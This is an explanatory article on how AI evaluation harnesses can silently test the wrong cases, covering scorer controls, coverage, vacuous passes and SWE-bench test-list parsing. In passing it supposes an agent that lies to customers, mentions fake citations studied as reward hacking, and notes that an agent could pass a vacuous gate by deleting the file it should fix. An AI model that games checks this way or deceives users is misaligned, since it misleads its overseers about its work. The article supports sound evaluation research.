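# Verifying that an evaluation harness tests the cases it is meant to test

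## What an evaluation harness does and what it can aim at

An evaluation harness is software that runs an AI system on a set of test cases and scores the results. It loads the cases, gives each one to the system, passes the output to a scoring component and averages the verdicts. Researchers used to write a separate script for each test, but general frameworks now handle many tests. Two examples are the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect, the framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

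Developers often check the scoring component by giving it a case whose answer they already know, which is called a positive control. This doesn't test whether the harness picks the right cases, and a harness that picks the wrong ones can still print a normal-looking number.

### One evaluation from start to finish

UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect contains an evaluation short enough to follow line by line. Its task list is MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. The code specifies four choices about what to test: the dataset, the portion to load (`test`), the column with the problem and the column with the reference answer.

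A filter then narrows the list. The tutorial's command includes the option `--limit 50`, which limits the run to 50 problems while the developer is still working on the code. UK AISI's *Datasets*, the companion page on loading test cases, gives other ways to narrow it: a slice such as the first hundred records, a list of case numbers, a wildcard such as `*_advanced` that picks every case whose name ends that way, or a condition on a label, such as category equal to "advanced". The label must match exactly, so the filter drops a case labelled "Advanced", with a capital A, without raising an error.

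The harness then calls the model. The command names the model, and the code wraps each problem in a prompt that asks for a last line beginning with "ANSWER:". The call also depends on other choices, such as which company hosts the model and the reasoning effort, which sets how much the model works through a problem before it answers. These settings do not always reach the host correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at three levels of reasoning effort through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. One host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct setting from OpenRouter, so the runs meant to compare the three levels all tested the same configuration, and the model performed the same in each.

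The model's reply goes into the transcript, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the complete record of one attempt, including tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. In the MATH example, the scorer only searches the reply for the "ANSWER:" line and takes what follows. If it finds no such line, it records "incorrect" with the note "No answer", so a correct solution in the wrong format counts as a failure.

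If the line exists, the scorer uses a model to check whether the extracted expression is equivalent to the reference answer, since expressions such as 2x+3 and 3+2x are mathematically equal even though their text differs. Someone also has to choose this judge model, and the example's code uses the default, which is the model under test.

Finally, the harness averages the verdicts and prints an accuracy and a standard error. If the developer forgets to remove `--limit 50` before the final run, the only sign of the mistake in those two figures would be a larger standard error. For a model that solves 80% of the problems, it would be about 5.7 percentage points on 50 problems, compared with 1.8 on all 500.

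The average also depends on which results the scorer counts. The MATH scorer counts unreadable replies as failures, while one task in CTI-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, leaves them out. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to that task's 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so the score is 100.0% under the benchmark's own rule and 0.2% if all 1,000 questions are counted.

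When a harness tests an agent, it also selects the machines the agent works on. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools and acting on what they return. In the tutorial's capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must find a hidden string on a Linux machine, and the harness supplies a command shell, a Python interpreter and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running them. In Inspect, each case can specify its own sandbox and the files to copy there, and a case can have several sandboxes (one in the documentation's example is named "victim"). A wrong entry in these settings can change which computer the agent works on.

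When testing agents, the scorer can also check evidence outside the transcript. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight. To check whether the reservation exists, the harness has to query the correct database.

### Targets, selectors and two kinds of error

A *target* is whatever a stage of the harness should act on, such as a dataset item, one line of a reply, a model version or a machine. (In Inspect's code, the word means only the reference answer.) A *selector* is any code or setting that determines which cases, or which part of a case, go on to the next stage. The option `--limit 50` and the search for the "ANSWER:" line are both selectors. The *scorer* is the component that turns a result into a verdict, using a rule, a unit test or a grading model. In the MATH example, the search for the line is inside the scorer's code, so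 a selection fault there is easy to mistake for a scoring fault.

The *intended set*, I, contains the cases the evaluation claims to cover. The *selected set*, S, contains the cases a stage actually received. Two basic errors are possible, and both are set differences:

- I \ S, the cases intended but not selected
- S \ I, the cases selected but not intended

A harness can omit intended cases and include unintended ones at the same time. If it is meant to select 100 cases and selects 100, but 20 of them do not belong, the counts match even though 20 intended cases are missing.

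How much does an omission matter? When S contains nothing from outside I, the error in the average is

mean(S) − mean(I) = (|I \ S| / |I|) × (mean(S) − mean(I \ S)).

The first factor is the share of intended cases that are missing, and the second is the gap between the model's average score on the remaining cases and its average on the missing ones. Losing cases at random therefore does little harm on average, but losing hard cases raises the score.

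Two real omissions show how widely the first factor can vary. Epoch AI reports that, because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The missing 23 are 4.6% of the set, so including them could not have changed the score by more than 4.6 percentage points. The paper on SecBench, another cybersecurity benchmark, reports 47,910 questions, but only 3,000 were released, and only 661 of those are in English, all of them multiple-choice. Berriche and colleagues scored these 661 and explained why. They make up 1.4% of the reported set, so arithmetic alone puts practically no limit on how much the other 98.6% could have changed the average. Both omissions were disclosed, but a reader who saw only the benchmark's name and a percentage would not have known about them.

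Ordinary preparation can introduce unintended cases. Evaluators try out prompts and settings on some items before the final run, and if those items also appear in the final run, the score partly reflects the tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls failure to separate tuning items from final-run items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It recommends three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, typically 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. The third set is the intended set, and any tuning item that appears in the final run belongs to S \ I.

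A score cannot reveal either error by itself, for a reason that is visible in the way Berriche and colleagues write one down. They treat the score of a model *m* as a chain of nested functions, which in words is

score(m) = aggregate(extract-and-score(infer(m, prompt(dataset)))).

Each function receives only what the function inside it returned, and the intended set appears nowhere in the expression. `dataset` stands for the items the harness loaded. If those are the wrong items, every later step can still run correctly on them, so detecting the mismatch requires a record of the intended set from outside this chain of functions.

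### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. The international guidance says evaluators should establish this before running anything, by defining the ability precisely and justifying the choice of tasks. A benchmark can lack construct validity even when its software runs exactly as coded. Anthropic describes a task in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen. The benchmark counted this as a failure. The scorer had received the right case and applied its criterion, but the criterion was flawed.

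Checking that the scorer judges correctly requires different evidence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing automated graders' judgements with human ones on a representative sample. For agent tasks, Anthropic suggests writing a reference solution, a known working output that should pass all the graders. If it passes, the task is solvable and the graders accept at least one correct answer.

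Neither kind of evidence shows whether the right cases reached the scorer. The forgotten `--limit 50` can happen even with an excellent benchmark and a faultless scorer. On this point, the international guidance mostly recommends keeping records: full logs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, and the settings. It also recommends small trial runs before the full one. Somebody still has to use the records to compare the selected cases with the intended ones.

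The research literature tends to make one distinction where there are two. Berriche and colleagues separate construct validity from "measurement reliability", and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, separate benchmark validity from "operational reliability", meaning whether the infrastructure carries out the measurement correctly. Both distinctions are sound, but they group scoring faults with selection faults, so a developer who has tested the scorer may assume that case selection works too.

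### What the users of 57 harnesses report

Zhao and colleagues have conducted the broadest survey of harnesses as software. They started with 45 harnesses from a curated list of machine-learning tools, then searched GitHub with 25 phrases to find more. They kept projects with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks) and some activity in the past year, and ended up with 57 harnesses.

To find out what these programs have in common, two of the researchers independently sorted the operations in each harness's documentation into categories they devised, a method known as open card sorting. Where the documentation was unclear, they read source code or ran components, and they compared labels until they agreed. They found no new kind of step after the 51st harness. The resulting model has five stages and nine steps. The right-hand column below applies the idea of selection to it.

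| Stage | What happens | What the harness selects |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | Installing the software, setting up credentials | Software version; the models and datasets within reach |
| Specification | Preparing the system under test, the inputs, and the references or judge | Cases, model, settings, reference answers |
| Execution | Running the system on the inputs | Cases to run; for agents, the environment they act in |
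| Assessment | Scoring single results, then aggregating | Part of the output to read; results to count |
| Reporting | Presenting scores in charts, dashboards, leaderboards | Runs and subgroups to show |

The researchers then collected 19,638 issues, the public reports that users file on GitHub, up to 6 January 2026. They labelled a random sample of 377 by hand, adjusted the instructions of a language-model classifier (Claude Haiku 4.5) until it agreed closely with their labels, and used it to classify the rest. Of all the issues, 16,560 concerned running evaluations. Each of these received one stage and, with few exceptions, one of ten root causes. Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) between the classifier and the humans was 0.93 for stages and 0.87 for causes. These figures seem to come from the same sample that guided the adjustments, so they may somewhat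 overstate the agreement. The two humans had a lower kappa with each other for causes, 0.76, before they discussed their differences.

The specification stage, which contains most selectors, accounts for 41.4% of the issues. Of the issues about preparing inputs, 76.4% concern loading stored benchmark data. GitHub issues include feature requests and questions, and missing features and poor documentation together make up 59.9% of what users reported about this stage, so the 41.4% is not a rate of selection errors.

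Missing or insufficient validation is closer to the subject. The category covers harnesses that fail to check their inputs, outputs or internal state and so let invalid conditions through. It accounts for 17.2% of all issues, behind missing features (24.3%) and documentation gaps (20.3%). Most other causes cluster in one or two stages. Missing validation does not: each of the five stages holds more than 10% of the issues with this cause, and assessment holds the most, at 22.7%. (This is different from causing a tenth of every stage's issues. The published shares imply that in specification it causes at most about 9%.)

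Zhao and colleagues attribute the spread to the way stages pass data to one another. Data can have the right format but the wrong meaning for the component that receives it. For example, a scorer that expects a probability for each possible answer may get only the winning answer, in a form that passes every type check. This can happen at every handover between stages, so the fault can appear anywhere. The explanation is plausible, but they do not test it, and a category this broad would probably spread out to some extent anyway. It does fit selection errors well, because a wrongly chosen test case is usually well formed and will pass a format check.

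The counts don't show how often such errors occur. An issue exists only because a user noticed something and reported it publicly, so a harness that silently drops cases and prints a believable score adds nothing to the 16,560. Users who never get a harness installed also never report faults in its scoring, which distorts comparisons between stages. The study doesn't weight issues by severity either, so a request for a new type of chart and a report of a filter that had discarded half a benchmark would each add one to the total.

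## What a passing positive control proves

In an evaluation that counts transcripts in which an agent lies to a customer, the positive control is a transcript that contains such a lie. The developer finds or writes one and checks that the scorer flags it. A negative control is a transcript without a lie, which the scorer should leave unflagged. Both ideas come from laboratory work. The US rules for medical laboratories, published in the eCFR, generally require a positive and a negative control each day a laboratory runs a qualitative test on patients' specimens.

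Now suppose the scorer flags the known lie, works through the real transcripts and flags almost none. It is natural to conclude that the agent rarely lies, but the conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The scorer detected the known case.
2. The scorer treats real cases as it treated the known one.
3. The real cases reached the scorer.

When the developer gives the known case directly to the scorer (a *scorer control*), a pass supports only premise 1, so the other two premises need separate evidence.

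### What it takes to show that the scorer works

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) gives an example of scorer controls from chemistry teaching, a protocol for checking how well a chatbot judges laboratory reports. The known good case is a report on making adipic acid from cyclohexene, with figures that Lavinda verified independently. The known bad cases are five versions of the report, each with a planted fault, such as giving the amount of cyclohexene as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres.

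Lavinda gave each version to the free tier of ChatGPT in a fresh conversation and asked for the yield and an evaluation. The chatbot caught three of the five faults. After Lavinda told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, it found the other two. It still identified all five when Lavinda asked it to go through the data line by line.

Lavinda ran each case once, graded the answers without blinding and could not tell which model had produced them, so three out of five is not an estimate of a detection rate. The pilot does show how much a control has to specify. The chatbot's result changed during the conversation, so a control that includes the follow-up message is poor evidence about a scorer that works without one. Detecting a fault also didn't guarantee a correct result. After spotting the litre error, the chatbot kept the yield at 51.2%, although the corrected figures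 give about 55.5%. With the sound report, the negative control, the chatbot raised some speculative doubts after its first answer but kept the correct yield.

Developers need both kinds of control because a change that improves the result on one can worsen it on the other. In an experiment from *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), the model Qwen-32B compared pairs of answers. A stricter prompt cut its errors on pairs of equal quality from 25.8% to zero, but the share of small real differences it caught fell from 94% to 50%. A developer who tested only equal pairs would have seen a perfect score and missed this drop. The size of the trade-off is uncertain because the strict-prompt sample was small and the comparison was not randomised.

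Without a negative control, a complete failure can go unnoticed. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of how models give way when a user pushes back, used a judge that wrote CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The code that parsed these verdicts looked for the string "CORRECT" first. Since "INCORRECT" contains that string, the code recorded every wrong answer as right. The first run showed 190 correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect. A known correct answer would have passed every time. The researchers caught the fault because 100% accuracy was impossible for such a small model, and because they had seen wrong answers in the transcripts.

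Overall agreement with human labels can't replace testing on known positives when positives are rare. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge assessed whether a description was faithful in each of 105 responses, and labelled all of them faithful. The researchers agreed on 102 and found inaccuracies in the other three, so the judge reached 97% agreement without detecting any of the inaccuracies.

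### How many cases a run should find

Even a scorer that does well on both kinds of control can produce a badly wrong count. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of detections to expect from a run is

expected detections = N × p × c × s.

Here N is the number of cases and p is the true rate of the behaviour. Coverage, c, is the share of true cases that reach the scorer, and sensitivity, s, is the share of those cases that the scorer detects. A scorer control measures s.

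Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 transcripts and the agent lies in 100 of them, so p is 1%. To save money, the harness first applies a keyword filter, and only 10 of the 100 lying transcripts pass it, so c is 0.1. The scorer's sensitivity is 0.95. The expected number of detections is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5, which gives a measured lying rate of about 0.1%.

Before the run, the developer gave the scorer 50 planted lies and it caught 48, about as many as expected with a sensitivity s of 0.95. This is good evidence about s, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 99%, but the reported rate is still ten times too low.

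Correcting for sensitivity does not help. The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it for language-model judges as

estimated rate = (r + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where r is the rate the judge reports, q₁ is its sensitivity and q₀ is its specificity, the share of cases without the behaviour that it correctly leaves unflagged. With no false alarms, q₀ is 1 and the formula reduces to r/q₁. In the example that is 0.095% / 0.95 = 0.1%. The correction restores the half a case that the scorer missed on average. It can't restore the 90 lying transcripts that the filter removed, because nothing in the formula depends on them.

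Dividing by the number of transcripts that passed the filter, instead of by 10,000, gives the right lying rate only if the filter drops the same proportion of lying and honest transcripts. If 1,000 transcripts pass and 10 of them contain lies, the corrected rate is 1%, which is right. If 2,000 pass with the same 10 lies, it is 0.5%, which is too low. There is no reason to expect equal proportions from a keyword filter, because it is meant to favour transcripts with the behaviour. If the filter works well, dividing this way makes the rate too high.

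In the extreme case, c is zero, and the expected number of detections is zero whatever the value of p. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that screens conversations with transaction agents, describes a similar problem with sensitivity. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and in one part of the study it flagged nothing. The Rogan–Gladen correction failed there because reweighting can't recover a true rate when there are no positives.

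Zero detections can be informative if c and s are known. Suppose all 10,000 transcripts reach the scorer (c = 1), which has a sensitivity of 0.95 (s = 0.95) and flags none of them. If the cases are independent, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3 / (N × c × s), or 0.03%. If only a tenth of the transcripts reach the scorer (c = 0.1), the limit rises to 0.3%. If c is unknown, the limit can't be calculated.

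Ecologists face the same two factors when they count animals. *An easily implemented single-visit survey method*, a paper about counting terrapins in Florida, separates availability bias from detection bias. Availability bias comes from animals that were underwater when the observer passed, and detection bias comes from animals that were in view but that the observer missed. Availability corresponds to c and detection to s.

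*The Devil We Don't Know*, an aerial survey of giant devil rays in the Mediterranean, suggests a way to measure availability. Researchers usually estimate how many visible animals an observer misses by having a second person search the same area, but a second person in the aircraft can't see a ray that is too deep either. The survey therefore based its correction on an earlier study, in which three tagged rays spent about 49% of daylight hours within 10 metres of the surface. Just as the survey couldn't estimate availability from its observers, a developer can't estimate c from the scorer's performance on planted cases.

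### A control tests only what comes after its entry point

The 50 planted lies are no evidence about the filter because they are added after it. Suppose the developer requires the scorer to catch at least 45 of them. A scorer with a sensitivity of 0.95 will do so about 96% of the time, whether the filter keeps every lying transcript or drops nine in ten.

Bayes' rule gives the effect on the developer's confidence:

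odds that the filter works, given a pass = prior odds × P(pass | filter works) / P(pass | filter broken).

The last ratio is 0.96 / 0.96, which is 1. A developer who was 80% confident in the filter before the control should be 80% confident after it. Planting 5,000 lies instead of 50 would give a more precise estimate of s, but the ratio would still be 1. (One might trust a team more because it bothers to run controls, but that is a reason to trust the team, and it has nothing to do with how many planted lies the scorer caught.)

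A control tests only the stages after its entry point, and only along the path it takes through them. The reference solutions that Anthropic recommends and the reference patches in SWE-bench, which the next section discusses, both enter at the scorer. A known case tests the filter only if it enters before the filter, as in a start-to-finish control.

The path a planted case takes through the scorer matters because many scorers have branches. If simple rules settle the obvious cases and a language model handles the ambiguous ones, a blatant planted lie may never reach the language model. It also matters where the developer reads the result. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a scoring process that combines several judge decisions into each final label. Most of those decisions could be correct and still be combined incorrectly. The researchers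 therefore asked six raters, four humans and two language models, to check the final labels, which are used to calculate the paper's headline figures.

Under the medical rules in the eCFR, laboratories must have control procedures that cover the complete analytic process, and they must test control materials in the same way as patients' specimens. If a test includes an extraction step, at least one control must be able to detect extraction errors, so it has to enter the process before that step. That control still can't detect a tube labelled with the wrong patient's name, because the control material doesn't come from a patient. Separate rules cover specimen collection and labelling.

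*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) had a problem similar to the filter example. Naboulsi collected 40,840 citations from the answers of twelve language models. Software first looked up each one in bibliographic and legal databases and accepted 8,860 as real. Only the other 31,980 went to a judge, a language model with web search. Naboulsi required the judge to agree with blind hand labels on at least 90% of a sample before using it at scale, and it agreed on 96% of 50 citations. (The sample was weak evidence because it contained only six fabrications, so a judge that labeled every citation real would have scored 88%.) Naboulsi later checked 20 of the citations that the databases had accepted and found 8 fabrications, which the judge had never received.

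Naboulsi had tested this shortcut, but on pilot data from a different model. The disagreement rate for accepted citations was 4.3%, below the preset limit of 8%. That result did not hold for the twelve models in the main study.

To correct the fault, Naboulsi gave the judge the 6,852 accepted citations whose verdicts could still change the result for an answer. The judge classified 1,836 of them as fabricated. The omissions were unevenly spread across the prompts. When the prompt asked for citations, 26.4% of the answers that cited anything were at risk of a missed fabrication, compared with 14.6% when it asked only for a longer answer. Before the correction, the measured fabrication rate for post-trained models was 12.6 percentage points higher under the first prompt than under the second. The correction raised the difference to 28.4 points.

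### Whether the scorer treats real cases like known ones

A planted case is often clearer than a real one, since its author wanted there to be no doubt about the answer. A scorer could catch nearly all the planted lies but miss the subtle ones that real agents tell. It could also make more mistakes on some models or prompts than on others.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's error rates from one model in a Rogan–Gladen correction for another requires "judge invariance", the assumption that the judge errs at the same rates on both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption. Its judge compared 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers of the same paper and decided whether the points in each pair were similar. The researchers measured a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out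 of 94 on a sample that contained no pairs from two human reviewers, then applied those rates to human pairs as well. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

Crayton (2026) examined how much a scorer's errors vary between prompts in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under six prompt conditions. Some prompts applied pressure, for example by insisting that the invented thing was real. An automatic scorer labelled each response according to whether it made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. Crayton then sampled 288 responses, 48 from each condition, and compared the scorer's labels with those of another language model.

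The scorer looked good over the whole sample, with an F1 score of 0.916. F1 combines sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive), and a perfect score is 1. The scorer caught 120 of the 124 positives, so a positive control would very probably have passed.

The false-positive rates varied more, from 2.6% (1 of 38 negative responses) in the Soft cue condition to 33.3% (7 of 21) in the Spontaneous condition. The scorer also caught all 27 positives in the Spontaneous condition, so someone who ran only positive controls there would have seen a perfect result, even though the scorer wrongly flagged a third of the negatives.

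These samples are small. Crayton's test of whether the false-positive rates differ between conditions gave p = 0.105, so chance could explain the spread. Crayton estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 292 negative responses per condition. The audit therefore shows that a scorer can have a good pooled score despite large differences between prompts, but it doesn't establish whether this scorer really has such differences.

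#### How scoring errors enter a comparison

Crayton gives an exact formula for the damage that unequal errors do. For a prompt condition j, the scorer overstates the true rate by

b_j = α_j(1 − p_j) − β_j p_j,

where p_j is the true rate, α_j is the false-positive rate and β_j is the share of positives that the scorer misses, or 1 − s. False alarms push b_j up and misses push it down, which is why Crayton calls it a signed error. If a study compares conditions A and B, then

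reported difference − true difference = b_A − b_B.

The two extreme conditions illustrate this. In the Spontaneous condition, the scorer made seven false alarms and no misses in 48 responses, so the signed error b is +14.6 points. In the Soft cue condition, it made one false alarm and three misses, so b is −4.2 points. The two conditions differ by 54.2 points under the scorer's labels but by 35.4 points under the reference labels. The extra 18.8 points are the difference between the two signed errors.

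A comparison between two prompts can still be wrong even if the scorer has the same error rates on both. If the scorer wrongly flags 10% of negatives and misses 10% of positives under each prompt, true rates of 60% and 20% will come out as 58% and 26%, which reduces the difference from 40 points to 32. To know the error in a comparison, a developer needs the true rates as well as the scorer's error rates.

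Crayton's scorer also had two paths. Rules labelled the clear responses, and a router sent ambiguous ones to a second judge, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The signed error for a condition is then

b = q e₁ + (1 − q) e₀,

where q is the share of responses that go to the second judge, e₁ is the average signed error on those responses and e₀ is the average signed error on the rest. The router is a selector, and it can distort a comparison even if neither path changes. Say the average error is +10 points on the second judge's path and zero on the other. A prompt that sends 20% of responses to the judge has an error of +2 points, and one that sends 60% has an error of +6. The comparison is off by 4 points, and separate controls on each path would not reveal it, because the cause is the change in q.

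In a separate audit of 550 responses, which Crayton weighted towards difficult cases, 48% went to the second judge. F1 was 0.545 on these and 0.762 on those the rules handled alone. The second judge receives the harder cases by design, so this gap doesn't show that it is worse.

#### Why the audit sample matters

Precision also differed greatly between the two audits. For prompts that appealed to authority, it was 63.3% in the difficult sample and 96.6% in the balanced one. For neutral requests to reconsider, it was 66.7% and 95.8%, respectively. The intervals around these figures are wide, but precision always depends partly on the sample, because it varies with how common positives are as well as with the scorer.

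The share of flagged cases that are true positives depends on how common positives are, so a control set with many planted positives can greatly overstate that share for a real run. Suppose a scorer has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. On a control set that is half positive, about 90% of the cases it flags are true positives. In a run where 1% of the cases are positive, only about 9% are, even though the scorer's error rates are the same.

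#### The same cases under different prompts

To find out whether scoring errors changed the results, Crayton had the responses to four follow-up prompts relabelled for 300 pairs of a model and a question, 1,200 responses in total. One comparison was between a neutral request to reconsider and a message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge. The message increased the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the automatic scorer's labels, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8), so there may have been no effect. The scorer overstated the difference by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8).

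Of the other two comparisons, one fell from 11.3 points to 7.0 but stayed clearly positive, and the other barely changed, from −16.3 to −16.7. The scorer was nearly exact for one comparison and about four times too high for another, so no single accuracy figure could have described how much to trust it.

Crayton also tried a Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each prompt, taken from the 288-response audit. This reduced the 11.3-point difference to 3.2 points, but the interval, from −14.6 to 19.7, is too wide to be useful. Relabelling the cases gave a much more precise estimate.

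The reference labels also came from language models. Mistral Large 3 was the primary rater, and MiniMax M3 independently labelled all 1,200 responses. Their labels differed on 4.75% of the responses, and both sets gave 2.3 points for the comparison that shrank. This agreement is some reassurance, but two language models can share a mistake, and Crayton collected no human labels. Changing seven of the 600 labels behind the 2.3-point figure could reduce it to zero. The study measures how far the automatic scorer departs from another language model, which may itself be wrong. The signed-error formula doesn't depend on the raters, since it follows from the definitions.

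#### A scorer that changes during the run

Even a control made of realistic cases can go out of date. The judge in Naboulsi's study classified 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, then 49.1% of the next 7,500 and 49.8% of the last 7,980. The mix of models, prompts and questions stayed almost the same, so Naboulsi concluded that the judge had changed, though the cause remains unknown. A control that passed at the start of the run would not have detected this change.

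### Does anyone expect a scorer control to test selection?

A scorer control is meant to test the scorer, not the selection of cases, and a pass is useful evidence that the scorer works. A developer who uses it only to debug the scoring code has made no mistake.

The report's mistake is to then claim that "the agent lied in 0.1% of transcripts". That claim covers all 10,000 transcripts, but the control supports a claim only about those the scorer received. If 2,000 transcripts passed the filter, the developer could write that the scorer flagged 10 of those 2,000 and had caught 48 of 50 planted lies. The evidence supports every part of that sentence, and a reader can see that 8,000 transcripts were not scored.

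Crayton proposes that researchers state the outcome, the two prompts, the target population and the sampling plan for which they validated a scorer, instead of describing it as valid in general. This would make many reports clearer about what they claim to cover. It wouldn't catch the keyword filter by itself, because a developer can name all 10,000 transcripts as the target population without checking how many reached the scorer.

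Naboulsi did more than most researchers to make the study's fault visible. The study's written rules stated exactly which citations the judge would skip and required Naboulsi to record an amendment if disagreement on those citations exceeded 8%. A hand check of 20 citations was enough to trigger the amendment.

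## Cases that never reach the scorer

If a filter lets nothing through, the evaluation can still pass, because no case can fail when none are selected. Python's function `all`, which checks whether every item in a list is true, returns `True` for an empty list. Safety evaluations are especially exposed because an empty run produces the result everyone hopes for, "no transcripts flagged". An average is somewhat safer because dividing by zero cases raises an error or gives "not a number", unless a later step replaces that with a default.

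A *vacuous pass* is a pass that holds only because the harness tested nothing. Pytest, a widely used Python test runner, guards against the simplest kind. If it finds no tests, it prints "no tests ran" and exits with code 5 instead of 0, the code for success, which normally stops an automated pipeline. But pytest doesn't count the cases inside a test function. If a function loops over an empty list of transcripts, the loop never runs and pytest reports one passed test. If the developer instead has pytest generate a separate test for each transcript, an empty list gives one skipped test by default, and the exit code is still 0.

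### How model checkers detect a vacuous pass

A model checker is a program that determines whether a hardware or software design satisfies a stated property. Its users met this problem long before anyone evaluated language models. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives a standard example, the property that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement:

AG(req ⇒ AF ack).

AG means "at every point on every possible path" and AF means "eventually, on every path from here". A system that never makes a request satisfies the property, whatever its acknowledgement circuit does.

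Beer and colleagues gave the usual definition in 2001. A formula φ passes vacuously in a model K, with respect to a subformula ψ, if replacing ψ with any other formula x doesn't change the result. In the example, ψ could be "AF ack". If the design still passes whatever demand replaces the acknowledgement, the acknowledgement played no part in the pass.

Only one of the infinitely many replacements for "AF ack" needs checking here. "AF ack" is on the right of the implication, so a stronger condition there makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, and the strongest condition is "false". Substituting it gives AG(req ⇒ false), which means that no request ever occurs. A design that satisfies this version also satisfies every other version, so a second run of the model checker, on this version, shows whether any replacement can change the result.

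A developer can do the same with an evaluation harness by swapping the scorer for one that fails every case. If the harness still reports a pass, no cases reached the scorer. However, this test only detects a problem when every case is missing. If just one of 10,000 transcripts reaches the scorer, the harness reports a failure as expected, and the developer can't tell whether the other 9,999 were scored.

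In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) looked for vacuous checks in software that runs agents. They call the check that decides whether an agent has finished its work a gate, and they count a gate as vacuous if it passes when the thing it checks is missing. An agent could pass such a gate by deleting the file it was supposed to fix. They found 47 vacuous gates in 57 agent loops from their own catalogue, all in code that had shipped and passed review. They measured only their own code, so the result doesn't show how common vacuous gates are elsewhere, but it suggests that reviewers can easily miss them.

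One of the 47 was a gate for catching invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from the same reference set that it checked citations against, so a made-up case in a reporter (a published series of court decisions) missing from the set did not match the pattern and was never checked. Scorer controls could easily have missed this, because a real citation would pass and a made-up case in a reporter in the set would presumably fail, both as intended.

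Bhardwaj and colleagues treat "there was nothing to check" as a finding about the agent's work, because the agent owns the files that the gate inspects. In an evaluation, the harness owns the list of cases, so an empty list is a fault of the harness. It should stop the run and never count as a result for the model.

### SWE-bench and its lists of required tests

SWE-bench shows how selection can fail when the set is not empty. In each task, an agent receives a real Python project and a description of a problem, then writes a patch. The harness applies the patch, runs the project's unit tests and checks the results against two lists.

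The benchmark's creators produced these lists by running the tests before and after applying a reference patch (the fix the project's developers had adopted) and parsing the logs. Tests that failed before the patch and passed after it went on the FAIL_TO_PASS list, and tests that passed both times went on the PASS_TO_PASS list. An agent solves a task if its patch passes every test on both lists.

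The parser therefore helps select the tests, since a test it misses doesn't get on a list. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SWE-bench has a separate parser for each project, built from hand-written text patterns and averaging 23 lines of code. The one for Django, a web framework, looks for lines that end in "... ok" and takes everything before that as the test's name. But Django sometimes prints the name on one line and a description with the result on the next. In the task django-13710, the parser missed the name `test_immutable_content_type` and recorded a test called "Regression for #9362" instead.

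#### Why the reference patch passes anyway

Running the reference patch through the finished harness seems a natural way to check the lists. Write log(p) for the test log after patch p, and parse(log(p)) for the names that the parser reads there as passed. The required tests on the two lists together are

R = parse(log(reference)),

and a patch p solves the task if R ⊆ parse(log(p)). For the reference patch, this condition becomes

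parse(log(reference)) ⊆ parse(log(reference)),

which is true for every parser, provided the tests give the same results each time. A parser that misses half the tests writes half a list, and the reference patch passes it. (A parser that missed every test would give an empty list, which any patch would pass, but the creators kept only tasks with at least one test that went from failing to passing.)

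The reference patch is equally likely to pass whether or not the parser works, so a pass is no evidence about the parser. Running the patch can still reveal other faults. For example, if a project's tests stop running because its environment has changed since the lists were made, the required names will be missing from the new log and the reference patch will fail.

The damage from a parsing error depends on its kind. If a test is missing from the lists, a patch can break it without penalty. A wrong name is often harmless, because the parser produces the same wrong name in both logs, so "Regression for #9362" still identifies the real test. But if two tests have the same description, the parser stores both results under one name, and the second overwrites the first, so a pass can hide a failure.

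#### What a better parser found

Yu and colleagues wrote an improved parser that checks whether the text before "ok" has the form of a test name and, if not, searches backwards through the log for a line that does. They corrected the lists for two subsets of the benchmark, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, and rescored the patches that agents had submitted. In the Django task django-15278, the old parser had misread 55 entries on the PASS_TO_PASS list. One of them was the log message "Tests altering of the primary key."

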